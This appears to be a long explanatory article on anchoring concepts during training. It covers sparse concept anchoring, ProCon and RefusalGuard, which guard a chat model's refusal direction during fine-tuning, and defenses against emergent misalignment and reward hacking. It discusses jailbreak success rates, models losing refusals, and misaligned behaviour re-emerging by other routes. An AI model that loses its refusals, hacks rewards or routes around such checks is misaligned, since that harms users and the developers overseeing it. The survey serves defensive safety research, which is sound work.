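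It's easy to train a color autoencoder 60 times and keep the best run, but nobody will do that with a large language model. The variation between runs may have a simple fix. Manifund's *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, the funding page for Fraser's follow-up project, reports that the variation disappeared once deletion redirected red to a set target instead of leaving its destination to chance.

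### What the penalties cost

The penalties only slightly increase the computation needed for each training step. But *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* reports that the networks needed longer training, and describes 96,064 examples as a lot for such a simple task.

Tuning is the larger burden. Attraction and repulsion conflict over red because the repulsion term, $z_1^2$, is at its maximum of 1 exactly where the attraction term is 0. Repulsion also acts on every example, while attraction acts on fewer than one in a thousand. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore made repulsion strong at the start, to clear the dimension, and then let attraction dominate. They watched the points move during training and adjusted the schedules by hand, and found no fixed weights that worked well. For one concept, the design with repulsion needed three schedules with ten hand-set points in total.

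Reserving a dimension also takes more capacity from a language model than from a color autoencoder. If the superposition hypothesis is right, language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so many other features can no longer share each reserved dimension. Losing one dimension out of several thousand makes little difference, but Fraser and Wielopolski don't know how many concepts a developer could anchor before the competing penalties started to hurt performance.

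The schedules give slight evidence of stability. In the design with repulsion, the penalty on $z_1^2$ dropped to nearly zero halfway through the 1,500 steps, and the dimension was still clear enough at the end for a selective deletion. But the colors were the same throughout, and the attraction term was still active. Fraser and Wielopolski didn't switch off all the penalties and train on something new, so the experiments don't show whether red would stay on that dimension or whether cyan would return to it.

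### Red in a small transformer

In July 2026, Fraser began testing the method on small transformers that complete equations such as "red + blue = purple". According to the Manifund page, attraction alone was again not enough. Red lined up with its assigned direction in the residual stream, but all the other colors drifted toward it too. Adding repulsion kept the other colors nearly perpendicular to that direction, with reddish ones in between. The model mixed colors about as accurately as one trained without the penalties.

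The labels in these experiments covered whole equations, as a label on a passage of text would, and didn't identify the red token. Pulling every token in a labeled equation toward red's direction would also move the plus sign, so Fraser used a soft minimum, which concentrates the pull on whichever position is already closest to that direction. The pull then settled by itself on the red color, whether red came first or second.

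Fraser could drop the attraction schedule and half of the training, but not the repulsion schedule. Replacing it with a constant penalty of the same total strength removed the smooth gradation from red to non-red.

Fraser had not yet suppressed or deleted red in a transformer, which is the harder test. In the autoencoder, all the information the decoder receives about a color passes through four or five numbers. A transformer's residual stream is much wider, and attention can bring in information from other tokens. A model could satisfy the attraction term by placing a copy of a concept in the assigned direction while still using another copy elsewhere. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists this kind of bypass as an open question.

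The same article addresses a related worry, that training on a model's internals teaches it to hide things. It argues that the penalties never discourage the model from representing a concept and only influence where it does so. That seems right for attraction, and it is an important difference from penalizing a model whenever a probe detects cheating. But the model could still keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere, because this loss doesn't penalize one.

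Red is an attribute of an input rather than a goal, but one of Fraser's planned experiments comes closer to a disposition. It would test whether suppression can stop a model from completing equations while leaving it able to judge whether a finished equation is true. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, is the leading candidate for later work on language models.

### Labeling every concept

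Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and others introduced in 2020, are an older and stricter way to give concepts known locations. The network first predicts a list of named concepts, one per unit, and then computes its answer from that list alone. An X-ray model might predict "enlarged heart" and "fluid around the lungs" before it predicts a disease. A person can read the list and correct an entry. The original version needs a label for every concept in every training example, though later versions need fewer labels. The network also can't distinguish two inputs that produce the same list.

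Narayanan, Majumdarr and Parbhoo (2026), in *Continual Learning Without Continual Training*, loosen the bottleneck. Their encoder turns an image into 16 numbers, and a classifier uses all 16. A separate output, called an auxiliary head, has to predict the named concepts from the same numbers during training. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concepts}}$$

During training, the head encourages the model to encode the concepts in the 16 numbers, which can still carry other information. The final classification doesn't use the head. Training also determines which directions the head uses, whereas Sparse Concept Anchoring assigns a concept to a direction in advance.

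For the handwriting experiments, Narayanan and colleagues trained the encoder on letters, with seven concepts such as "loop" and "vertical stroke". They flipped each concept label with 10% probability every time they used it, so about 52% of the seven-label lists ($1 - 0.9^7$) contained at least one error. Random flips like these are fairly harmless, since a concept that is present still gets the right label nine times out of ten. On chest X-rays with the same error rate, the head ranked images with a given finding above images without it 76% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers didn't try other error rates or compare with clean labels.

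They also looked at a more systematic mistake in their concept list, which assumes that a 7 has a diagonal stroke. Many people write that stroke almost vertically, which makes the 7 resemble an open-topped 4. They paired open-topped 4s with the 7s whose predicted concepts were most similar. Using only the predicted concepts, the classifier called both digits a 7 in 88% of pairs. Using all 16 numbers, it got both right in 85%. The additional numbers therefore made up for a flaw in the labels, but they also mean that the named concepts no longer account for everything the classifier uses.

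After this training, Narayanan and colleagues froze all the weights. The model learns each later task only from a few labeled examples given as additional input. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks at the end of each sequence.

| Later tasks | Concept-trained encoder | Same classifier, standard image features | Best method that updates weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two new ones at a time | 79.4% | 63.8% | 74.9% |
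| Digits at new rotations | 78.9% | 78.5% | 95.8% |
| Tuberculosis in X-rays from new hospitals | 74.9% | 66.8% | 81.4% |

Narayanan and colleagues write that their model forgets least in every setting, but their results show another method forgetting slightly less in each of the three settings. They also report no run without the concept loss, so the head's contribution to these scores is unclear. Freezing the weights guarantees that a concept won't move, but the model then can't be trained any further.

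Stable concepts didn't guarantee stable behavior. In one run, accuracy on the digits 2 and 3 dropped from 80% to 56% after 6 and 7 were introduced, even though the predicted concepts for those images had changed by only about 0.03 each. Most of the new errors were 2s that the classifier labeled as 7s, because the stored examples of 7 had nearly the same strokes.

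## Holding the refusal direction in place during fine-tuning

Fraser and Wielopolski chose a direction for red before training began. A developer who fine-tunes an existing chat model can't do this, because the model already has its own directions for the concepts that matter. But the developer can find one of those directions and add a training penalty for changing it. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried this with refusal in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests late in their training, and further fine-tuning often makes them comply again, even when the new data are harmless.

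### Finding the direction

To find the refusal direction, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. If $\mu$ is the average activation for harmful requests at some layer and $\nu$ the average for harmless ones, the direction at that layer is

$$r = \frac{\mu - \nu}{\lVert \mu - \nu \rVert}$$

Du and colleagues took this method from Arditi and others, who showed in 2024 that adding the direction to the activations makes a chat model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) treats these two effects as tests that a candidate direction must pass.

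Refusing a request is different from recognizing that it is harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations along a separate harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction usually didn't. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A model can apparently lose its tendency to refuse while keeping the recognition of harm that refusal relies on. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, so that an attacker can't easily suppress one alone.

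### How far it drifts

Du and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. The models were LLaMA2 (7 billion parameters), LLaMA3 (8 billion) and Qwen2 (7 billion). The researchers trained LoRA adapters for ten passes through the data. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

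The refusal direction drifted in all three models. It changed most sharply in the first epoch and comparatively little in the last five. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss is highest at the start, which makes the first updates the largest. In the two LLaMA models, the drift grew toward the later layers. In Qwen2, it was largest in the middle layers, though it was also large in the later ones.

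Some of this drift may come from the measurement. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that the refusal direction, when recalculated during fine-tuning, was very unstable and often failed the two tests. Du and colleagues don't report running those tests on their later directions, so the new difference between averages may partly reflect something other than refusal.

### The ProCon penalty

Their method, ProCon (projection constraint), leaves the original direction $r$ fixed and penalizes changes in how far each activation lies along it:

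$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{\text{layers}} \sum_{\text{tokens}} \left| r \cdot x - r \cdot x_0 \right|$$

Here $x$ is the current activation for a token in a training answer, $x_0$ is the original model's activation for the same token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is averaged over training examples.

The penalty does not restrict changes at right angles to $r$. Suppose activations have two dimensions and $r = (1, 0)$. A token's activation starts at $(1, 2)$, so its projection onto $r$ is 1. If training moves it to $(1, 7)$, the projection is still 1 and the penalty is zero, although the activation has moved by 5. If training moves it to $(3, 2)$, the projection rises to 3 and the penalty is $2\alpha$.

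That freedom lets the refusal direction itself turn. Suppose the average activation is $(4, 0)$ for harmful requests and $(0, 0)$ for harmless ones. If the harmless average moves to $(0, -3)$, neither average's projection onto $r$ changes, but the difference between the averages becomes $(4, 3)$. Its cosine with the original direction is 0.8, so the refusal direction has turned by about 37 degrees.

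Refusal can also weaken without any drift in the direction. If the harmful average falls from $(4, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, the direction is still $(1, 0)$ and the cosine is 1, but harmful requests produce only a quarter of the original signal. ProCon would penalize this change only if the training data contained harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning data contain few or none, which is a good reason to add some. Du and colleagues added 1,000 safety examples in some runs, arguing that the penalty works better when the data cover both sides of the refusal direction.

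### Attack success and task accuracy

Du and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2 when they kept the penalty on throughout training. An $\alpha$ of 1 or 2 prevented more attacks but reduced the improvement in reasoning. They therefore also tried a warm-up, training with an $\alpha$ of 1 or 2 for a few epochs and then running the usual ten epochs with no penalty.

The table gives the average success rate of six kinds of attack. Two kinds are plain harmful requests, and four use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a refusal. An attack counts as successful unless the answer contains one of a list of harmless expressions, such as an apology or refusal. For the last column, the team mixed 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests into the training data. SWAT is an earlier method from some of the same researchers. It begins by training mainly the parts of the model whose changes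 do the least damage to safety, and it does not use the refusal direction.

| Method | LLaMA2 | LLaMA3 | Qwen2 | LLaMA2, harmful data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 6.12% | 5.73% | 18.91% | 6.12% |
| Ordinary tuning | 61.18% | 71.30% | 69.09% | 67.06% |
| Constant penalty | 28.82% | 62.70% | 36.27% | 55.97% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.49% | 37.88% | 33.52% | 39.82% |
| SWAT | 27.82% | 31.37% | 55.87% | 53.36% |
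| Safety data only | 35.27% | not reported | not reported | 46.43% |
| SWAT and safety data | 24.82% | 11.03% | 20.91% | 32.00% |
| Constant penalty and safety data | 17.00% | 12.49% | 21.15% | 21.55% |
| Strong early penalty and safety data | 12.88% | 9.15% | 17.58% | 15.21% |

None of this lowered accuracy much on the reasoning task. When tuned on harmless data, every LLaMA2 model in the table scored between 66.0% and 67.2% on 500 test problems, up from 41.6% before tuning. The ranges for the other two models were just as narrow.

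The constant penalty more than halved attack success on LLaMA2 but barely helped LLaMA3. The strong early penalty did better than the constant one on all three models. It beat SWAT by about 22 points on Qwen2 but lost to it on LLaMA3. Du and colleagues put the Qwen2 lead at 35.57 points in their text, but that is the lead over ordinary tuning. Smaller gaps, such as the one point between SWAT and the constant penalty on LLaMA2, may mean nothing. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that researchers usually run such experiments once, with one group of settings, and that different automatic judges can disagree about the same answer.

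Results also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On LLaMA3, the strong early penalty cut the success rate of one fixed jailbreak template from 96% to zero. An attack called PAIR, which writes a new prompt for each request, succeeded 76% of the time after ordinary tuning and 74% with the penalty.

Safety data alone lowered LLaMA2's attack success rate to 35.27%, and combining the data with either penalty worked better than using the data or the penalty alone. On LLaMA3, adding safety data to the constant penalty lowered attack success from 62.70% to 12.49%. There was no LLaMA3 run with safety data alone, so it isn't clear that the penalty contributed much to that result.

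Du and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how harmful the answers were, from 1 to 5. With the strong early penalty, LLaMA2 scored 1.39 without safety data and 1.44 with it. The drop in attack success from 20.49% to 12.88% may therefore reflect more refusal phrases rather than less harmful answers. On the other two models, the safety data improved both measures.

### After the penalty is dropped

The warm-up runs test what happens to a concept after the constraint on it is removed. Training continued for ten epochs after the warm-up with no penalty, yet the refusal direction ended closer to its original position than with a weak penalty throughout. Keeping a very light penalty during those ten epochs made little consistent difference. On LLaMA2 it lowered attack success by about 3 points, and on LLaMA3 one setting lowered it by about 3 points while another raised it by about 3.

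In the two-weight network, learning spread to the second weight as soon as the mask was gone. The refusal direction seems to have been more stable, even though the model learned most of the reasoning task after the penalty ended.

But the training data were the same during and after the warm-up. By the end of the warm-up, the model had seen every example several times and had probably learned the style of the answers, so the large early updates may have happened while the penalty was limiting them. New data would raise the loss again, and Du and colleagues didn't test whether the refusal direction would stay stable when that happened. LLaMA2 also lost some of its safety, since attacks still succeeded at more than three times the original rate by the end.

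The warm-up added about four epochs to the usual ten for the LLaMA models and about sixteen for Qwen2. Using safety data roughly halved the number of added epochs. Du and colleagues suspect that Qwen2 needed more because its original safety training was weaker, which fits the fact that attacks succeeded more often against it before tuning.

### Does less drift cause safer behavior?

Du and colleagues find that a penalty that reduces drift also reduces successful attacks, and they conclude that drift is one of the main causes of lost refusals. But a penalty on activations may also limit how much training changes the model overall, which could explain both results.

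Smaller changes can help. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the same LLaMA2 chat model on harmless instructions. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings lowered attack success from 15.96% to 4.62% and made the model slightly more useful. Models whose weights had moved further from the original also tended to be less safe. When the team added random noise to the weights instead of training them, the model lost its safety well before its general usefulness. Refusal therefore seems fragile even when the weight changes don't target it. Du and colleagues used one learning rate for ordinary tuning, so gentler settings might have closed part of the gap.

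The results for SWAT raise the same doubt. SWAT doesn't use the refusal direction, yet it did about as well as the constant penalty on LLaMA2 and better than either penalty on LLaMA3. Du and colleagues don't report how far the direction drifted under SWAT. If it drifted as far as in ordinary tuning, something other than drift must explain much of the lost safety.

Update size can't be the whole explanation either. Kim and colleagues found that a plain penalty on the distance between the new and old weights lowered attack success only from 15.96% to 14.42% on one data set and not at all on another. In *AsFT* (2025), penalizing weight updates along one set of directions made the model's answers less harmful, but penalizing them along another set did not, at any strength. If only update size mattered, both penalties should have helped.

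*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that keeping a model close to the original isn't enough to keep it safe. The researchers trained a model on harmful examples while holding its activations close to the original ones. Between steps 120 and 480, total drift stayed near 35, but the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59%. In a similar run that held the weights close instead, the share rose from 8% to 73% while the distance hardly changed. These runs deliberately pushed the model toward harm, so they are weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. The results also fit Du's account, because total drift combines movement in every direction and could hide a small movement along the one that matters.

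Lu and colleagues then built an anchoring penalty that doesn't use the refusal direction. On a few harmful requests, it keeps the final activation, just before the model picks its next token, near its original value. With eight requests, the average share of harmful answers fell from 70.7% to 5.7%, and a single request was nearly as effective. Applying the penalty at any earlier layer they tried left more than half the answers harmful, because later layers could undo its effect.

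Du and colleagues had found that penalizing only the last layer worked worse than penalizing all of them (48.33% against 28.82% on LLaMA2). But their method, ProCon, holds only one number per layer in place, mostly on harmless text, while Lu and colleagues hold a whole final-layer vector in place on harmful requests, which nearly fixes the model's answers to them. The success of Lu and colleagues' penalty suggests that developers can preserve refusals without directly controlling the refusal direction inside the network, though they didn't measure whether that direction drifted.

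Other work suggests that fine-tuning can weaken refusals without destroying the original refusal direction. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change the layer and token position at which researchers find the direction. Even so, writing the original model's direction into the weights of a LLaMA2 model tuned on medical data cut one jailbreak's success rate from 31% to 4%. The original direction evidently still worked when activated. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) studies weights instead of activations and finds that safety declines as the weights move toward "danger" directions, while the safety directions stay unchanged. On this account, the model loses refusals because it learns a competing tendency to comply.

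There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that avoiding the sensitive directions at the start is enough. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, consider updates that begin at right angles to the weights on which safety depends. They prove that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the loss bends training toward those weights. The movement grows at least with the square of training time $t$, and the harm grows with the square of the movement:

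$$\text{harm} \propto (t^2)^2 = t^4$$

Training twice as long would then do about 16 times the damage. This result applies only early in training, while the model is still close to its starting point. ProCon recalculates its penalty at every step, so it could correct some of this bending during the warm-up, but nothing would correct it afterward.

Together, these results make it likely that protecting something specific to refusal helps more than just keeping the model close to its old weights. They don't establish that a model becomes unsafe because its refusal direction turns. A simple control would apply ProCon's penalty to a random direction, at a strength that limits the updates equally. The vampire-and-werewolf direction in the label-free routing experiment shows why such a control matters.

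### RefusalGuard and a whole subspace

Refusal may involve more than one direction. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, start from earlier work that describes it as a cone, a set of positive combinations of several directions. They find $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the cone and make them the columns of a matrix $B$. To measure drift, they find the directions again at a later checkpoint and compute

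$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top} B_t \rVert_*$$

The starred norm adds up the singular values of the matrix, which here are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. With one direction, the drift is one minus the absolute value of the cosine. With two directions, suppose the new plane shares one direction with the old plane and is tilted by 60 degrees around it. The cosines are 1 and 0.5, so the drift is $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$. Rotating the two directions within their own plane gives a drift of zero because the subspace hasn't changed.

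RefusalGuard freezes the model's weights and trains small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers. If a module changes $h$ to $\tilde h$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \left\lVert B_0 B_0^{\top} (\tilde h - h) \right\rVert^2$$

The matrix $B_0 B_0^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the refusal subspace, so the rest of the edit is not penalized. But an edit outside the subspace at one layer passes through the frozen layers above it and may change the refusal signal there. ProCon would penalize such a change on its training text because it compares every layer with the original model, whereas RefusalGuard measures only what each module adds at its own layer.

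Asif and Amiri tracked an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 model over 1,000 training steps. Both runs used the same kind of module, and $\lambda$ was 0.1 for RefusalGuard.

| Step | Drift, no penalty | Attack success, no penalty | Drift, RefusalGuard | Attack success, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 7% | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 11% | 0.03 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.19 | 23% | 0.07 | 10% |
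| 1,000 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.11 | 12% |

Without the penalty, drift was again fastest at the start. It then slowed to less than a third of its early pace while attack success kept rising almost as quickly as before, so drift alone doesn't track the loss of safety very closely. The refusal signal also weakened, as in the example where the harmful average fell from $(4, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$. On harmful prompts, the part of the activations inside the original subspace shrank by 32%, compared with 10% for RefusalGuard.

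Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 brought attack success back to the original 7%, but the model's score on useful tasks fell from 0.781 to 0.749. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the score was 0.772. Asif and Amiri don't report a penalty on a random subspace of the same size, so these runs don't settle the causal question either.

In a harsher test, models were fine-tuned on just ten harmful examples. Attacks on LLaMA-3.1 from a standard set of harmful requests then succeeded 70.5% of the time with an ordinary LoRA adapter and 0.85% of the time with RefusalGuard. On grade-school mathematics, the model trained with RefusalGuard scored 67% and the one trained with LoRA scored 76%. The tables don't include the untuned model, so it isn't clear how much of this gap is skill lost during RefusalGuard training. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of freezing the weights.

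After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, attacks succeeded 36% of the time with LoRA and 3.5% of the time with RefusalGuard. Accuracy on the problems was 81.0% with LoRA and 79.3% with RefusalGuard. Training on medical questions and on general instructions gave similar results, with RefusalGuard's accuracy about 2 points lower than LoRA's.

RefusalGuard keeps its penalty on for the whole run, and Asif and Amiri didn't train the model further without it. The developer also has to control the training to use such a penalty. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can add one to every job, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

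## Anchoring many concepts at once, or refitting the detector as they move

ProCon and RefusalGuard protect only refusal. Penalties like theirs began as a way to stop a network from forgetting old tasks while it learns a new one, so they covered everything the network knew. The best known is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and others introduced in 2017. It adds this term to the loss:

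$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight's current value, $\theta_i^*$ is its value after the old task, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on it. A weight with an $F$ of 100 that moves by 0.1 adds as much to the loss as a weight with an $F$ of 1 that moves by 1. Other methods compare the old and new networks' outputs or activations on the same inputs and penalize the difference. The choice matters when the weights change but the outputs don't. For example, swapping two neurons increases a penalty on weights but not a penalty on outputs.

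### Choosing which concepts to hold

Holding everything near its old value also holds the things a new task needs to change. In *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (2026), Kowsar, Medri and colleagues separate the two before training. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Ideally each direction stands for one concept, and people can name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The strength of concept $j$ in an activation $h$ is

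$$f_j(h) = \max(0,\; e_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

where the autoencoder supplies $e_j$ and $b_j$ and stays frozen.

The method picks two sets of concepts. The task set contains those with the largest effect on the new task's loss. From the remaining concepts, the 128 that are most active on the new task's data form the retention set, because the update is most likely to disturb them. One penalty then confines the weight changes $\Delta W$ to the task concepts:

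$$\left\lVert (I - UU^\top)\,\Delta W \right\rVert^2$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions that span the task concepts, so only changes that write outside this space cost anything. The other penalty anchors the retention set $R$. It equals the method's measure of drift,

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{j \in R} \big(f_j(h(x)) - f_j(h_0(x))\big)^2$$

which is the average squared change in the retained concepts' strength between the original model ($h_0$) and the current one ($h$).

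Confining the weights can't guarantee low drift, because the directions of different concepts overlap. Suppose the only task direction is $(1, 0)$ and a retained concept has $e_j = (0.6, 0.8)$. An update that moves an activation by $(2, 0)$ is along the task direction, so the confining penalty is zero. But if the concept is active, its strength rises by $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, which adds $1.2^2 = 1.44$ to the drift.

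Kowsar and colleagues found the same thing in practice. Anchoring reduced drift, even in task concepts that it didn't cover. Confining moved the weight changes toward the task directions but did not control the drift of the retained concepts. They also report that anchoring every concept, including those the task needed, made the model worse at the new task. They show these three results in plots and describe them without giving numbers.

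They do report figures for their main experiments, in which they fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to recognize either types of aircraft or species of birds. They measured retention as the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images that it wasn't fine-tuned on. Its accuracy was 78.2% before fine-tuning.

| Penalty added to a LoRA adapter | Aircraft accuracy | Retention | Bird accuracy | Retention |
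|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 53.1% | 74.6% | 59.5% |
| Confining only | 59.8% | 66.3% | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| Anchoring only | 59.2% | 66.2% | 75.6% | 70.6% |
| Both | 60.1% | 72.0% | 76.4% | 73.2% |
| All concepts outside the task set anchored | 60.0% | 66.4% | 75.9% | 68.6% |

On the aircraft task, confining helped retention about as much as anchoring did, even though it didn't control drift. So the drift of these 128 concepts can't be the only cause of forgetting. The last row suggests that anchoring too many concepts mainly hurts retention. If those runs also included the confining penalty, as the rest of the comparison implies, anchoring thousands of concepts added almost nothing to the benefit of confining alone. Accuracy on the new task barely changed, which fits the idea that the harm comes from anchoring concepts the task needs.

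The combination lowers accuracy on some tasks, such as reading house numbers in photographs, where accuracy fell by roughly 3 to 4 points with all six kinds of adapter the team tried. In a language test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered 61.5% of a set of trivia questions before instruction tuning, 27.6% after ordinary tuning and 43.5% after tuning with both penalties. The penalties didn't worsen its responses to instructions.

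The model relies on the retained concepts. Setting them to zero lowered its accuracy on other images by about 10 percentage points, while deleting an equal number of randomly chosen active concepts made almost no difference. But they are general-purpose concepts, and the selection rule would probably miss a goal-relevant one. A concept such as "here is a chance to cheat" is rarely active on ordinary training data, so it wouldn't rank among the top 128. Adding it by hand might not help either, because the penalty is zero wherever the concept is inactive in both the old and the new model. In the aircraft experiment, anchoring the least active concepts gave 64.8% retention, no better than confining alone. ProCon has a similar weakness when its training data contain no harmful requests.

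### How much movement to allow

The model that drifts least isn't necessarily the best. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them and often supply the reward for further training. The researchers used a small model to label pairs of answers, trained a larger model on those labels, and tested it on preference data from other sources. During training, they penalized the average squared difference between the larger model's final-layer activations and those of the original model.

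Le and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The strongest penalty kept the activations closest to the original, but the weakest had or tied for the highest accuracy in all nine comparisons. Some penalty was usually better than none. A Llama model trained on one data set scored 77.6% on held-out examples from the same source with the weakest penalty and 75.7% without a penalty. On two other sources, it scored 61.2% instead of 54.4%, and 71.8% instead of 68.7%. They didn't try values between 0.0001 and zero, so the best strength may be even lower.

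The penalty doesn't always help. On one of the other sources, a Qwen model trained on the same data scored 56.8% with the weakest penalty and 59.4% with none. Training also takes somewhat longer with the penalty, about 14% in one run, because the original model has to process each example too.

For comparison, they penalized the distance between the new and old weights, treating every weight as equally important. On one new source, this improved the Llama model slightly more than the activation penalty did, but on the other it gave only about half the improvement over the small model. Penalizing changes in activations therefore seems the better compromise here, though neither penalty targeted an identified concept. The experiment shows how much the whole representation needed to be free to change, and a single concept that matters for safety might warrant a much stronger constraint.

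A tolerance band is another way to permit some movement. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, used one against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. For instance, a model can become more malicious by training on number sequences that a malicious model wrote. The researchers combined changes in the probabilities that the model gives to a fixed set of answers into a single drift score $\delta$. The penalty is

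$$\lambda\left[\max(0,\,\delta - \tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\,\tau_{\text{low}} - \delta)^2\right]$$

If the band runs from $-0.2$ to $0.2$, a drift of 0.15 adds no penalty and a drift of 0.5 adds a penalty of $0.09\lambda$. In one setting, this lowered the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number sequences. But because the score depends on output probabilities, the result doesn't show whether the trait's internal representation stayed in place.

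### Emergent misalignment and the cost to harmless learning

Fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code or giving wrong medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A company that fine-tunes models for customers would want a penalty that prevents it without interfering with harmless tasks.

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested for both. Their feature penalty, LDIFS, is the squared distance between the new and original models' residual streams at every fifth layer. They compared it with a KL penalty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. They also tried preventative steering, which adds a vector for bad behavior during training, and mixing in a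 small amount of ordinary chat data. They chose chat examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the original model did.

To test harmless learning, they taught the models arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. They also trained the models on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The figures for misaligned answers are averages over four sets of bad training data, and those for arithmetic are over three ways of redefining the symbols.

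| Method | Misaligned answers | Redefined arithmetic correct | Faroese questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 34.0% | 41.6% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 34.0% | 39.5% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.3% | 44.6% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% |
| Selected chat data | 1.0% | 35.7% | 40.3% |

The feature penalty had little effect on either harmless learning or misalignment, so the result is weak evidence about how much a penalty strong enough to prevent misalignment would interfere with harmless learning. The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the new arithmetic, as expected, because it penalizes every change in the model's answers and the task requires answers to which the original model gives very low probability. The penalty did no harm on the Faroese questions, so it may interfere only with tasks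 that contradict what the model has already learned.

Most of these scores come from single runs, so small gaps mean little. In a separate reinforcement-learning test on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a defense and to 87.7% with a KL penalty, but didn't improve with preventative steering. The selected chat data performed best overall, although that method doesn't hold any representation in place.

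The feature penalty may have failed because it treats all directions alike. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized movement along only 20 features of a sparse autoencoder. To find these features, they compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a copy that had become misaligned through training on bad financial advice. They took the features whose activity had changed most and tested them by changing the activations directly. They kept a feature if pushing it one way made the original model misbehave and pushing it the other way made the misaligned copy behave better. During fine-tuning, they penalized movement along these features only in the harmful direction.

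Emergent misalignment fell by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. But the trained task was to give bad advice or write insecure code, so the 4% drop doesn't show that the method impairs harmless learning. The choice of features matters, since penalizing features chosen at random, or only because they had changed most, worked partially at best.

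When training continued for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that freezing all the layers after the penalized one didn't prevent this, so those layers couldn't be solely responsible. Replacing the penalized layer's activations with the original model's during generation eliminated the misalignment. A new search at that layer then found other features that could produce the behavior, and penalizing the old and new features together kept misalignment lower.

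Training had apparently produced the same behavior another way, at or before the penalized layer. Keeping a set of features close to their original values is therefore not enough to contain a disposition, because other features can take over their role. Developers could repeat the search and extend the penalty, but they would have to notice each time the behavior returned.

### Restricting updates to trusted directions

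Developers can allow only directions that appear in good training, instead of blocking those that lead to bad behavior. Deng, Huang and colleagues tried this against reward hacking in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a preliminary study presented at an ICML 2026 workshop.

They first fine-tune the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition splits that change into simple parts, each of which writes to one output direction. The largest $K$ parts have output directions $u_1, \dots, u_K$ and sizes $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$. During reinforcement learning, the method replaces each gradient $G$ with

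$$G' = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i\, u_i u_i^\top G, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \sigma_j}$$

Suppose $K$ is 2 and the sizes are 3 and 1, so the factors $\alpha_i$ are 0.75 and 0.25. If a gradient's components are 4 along $u_1$, 4 along $u_2$ and 5 in another direction, they become 3, 1 and 0.

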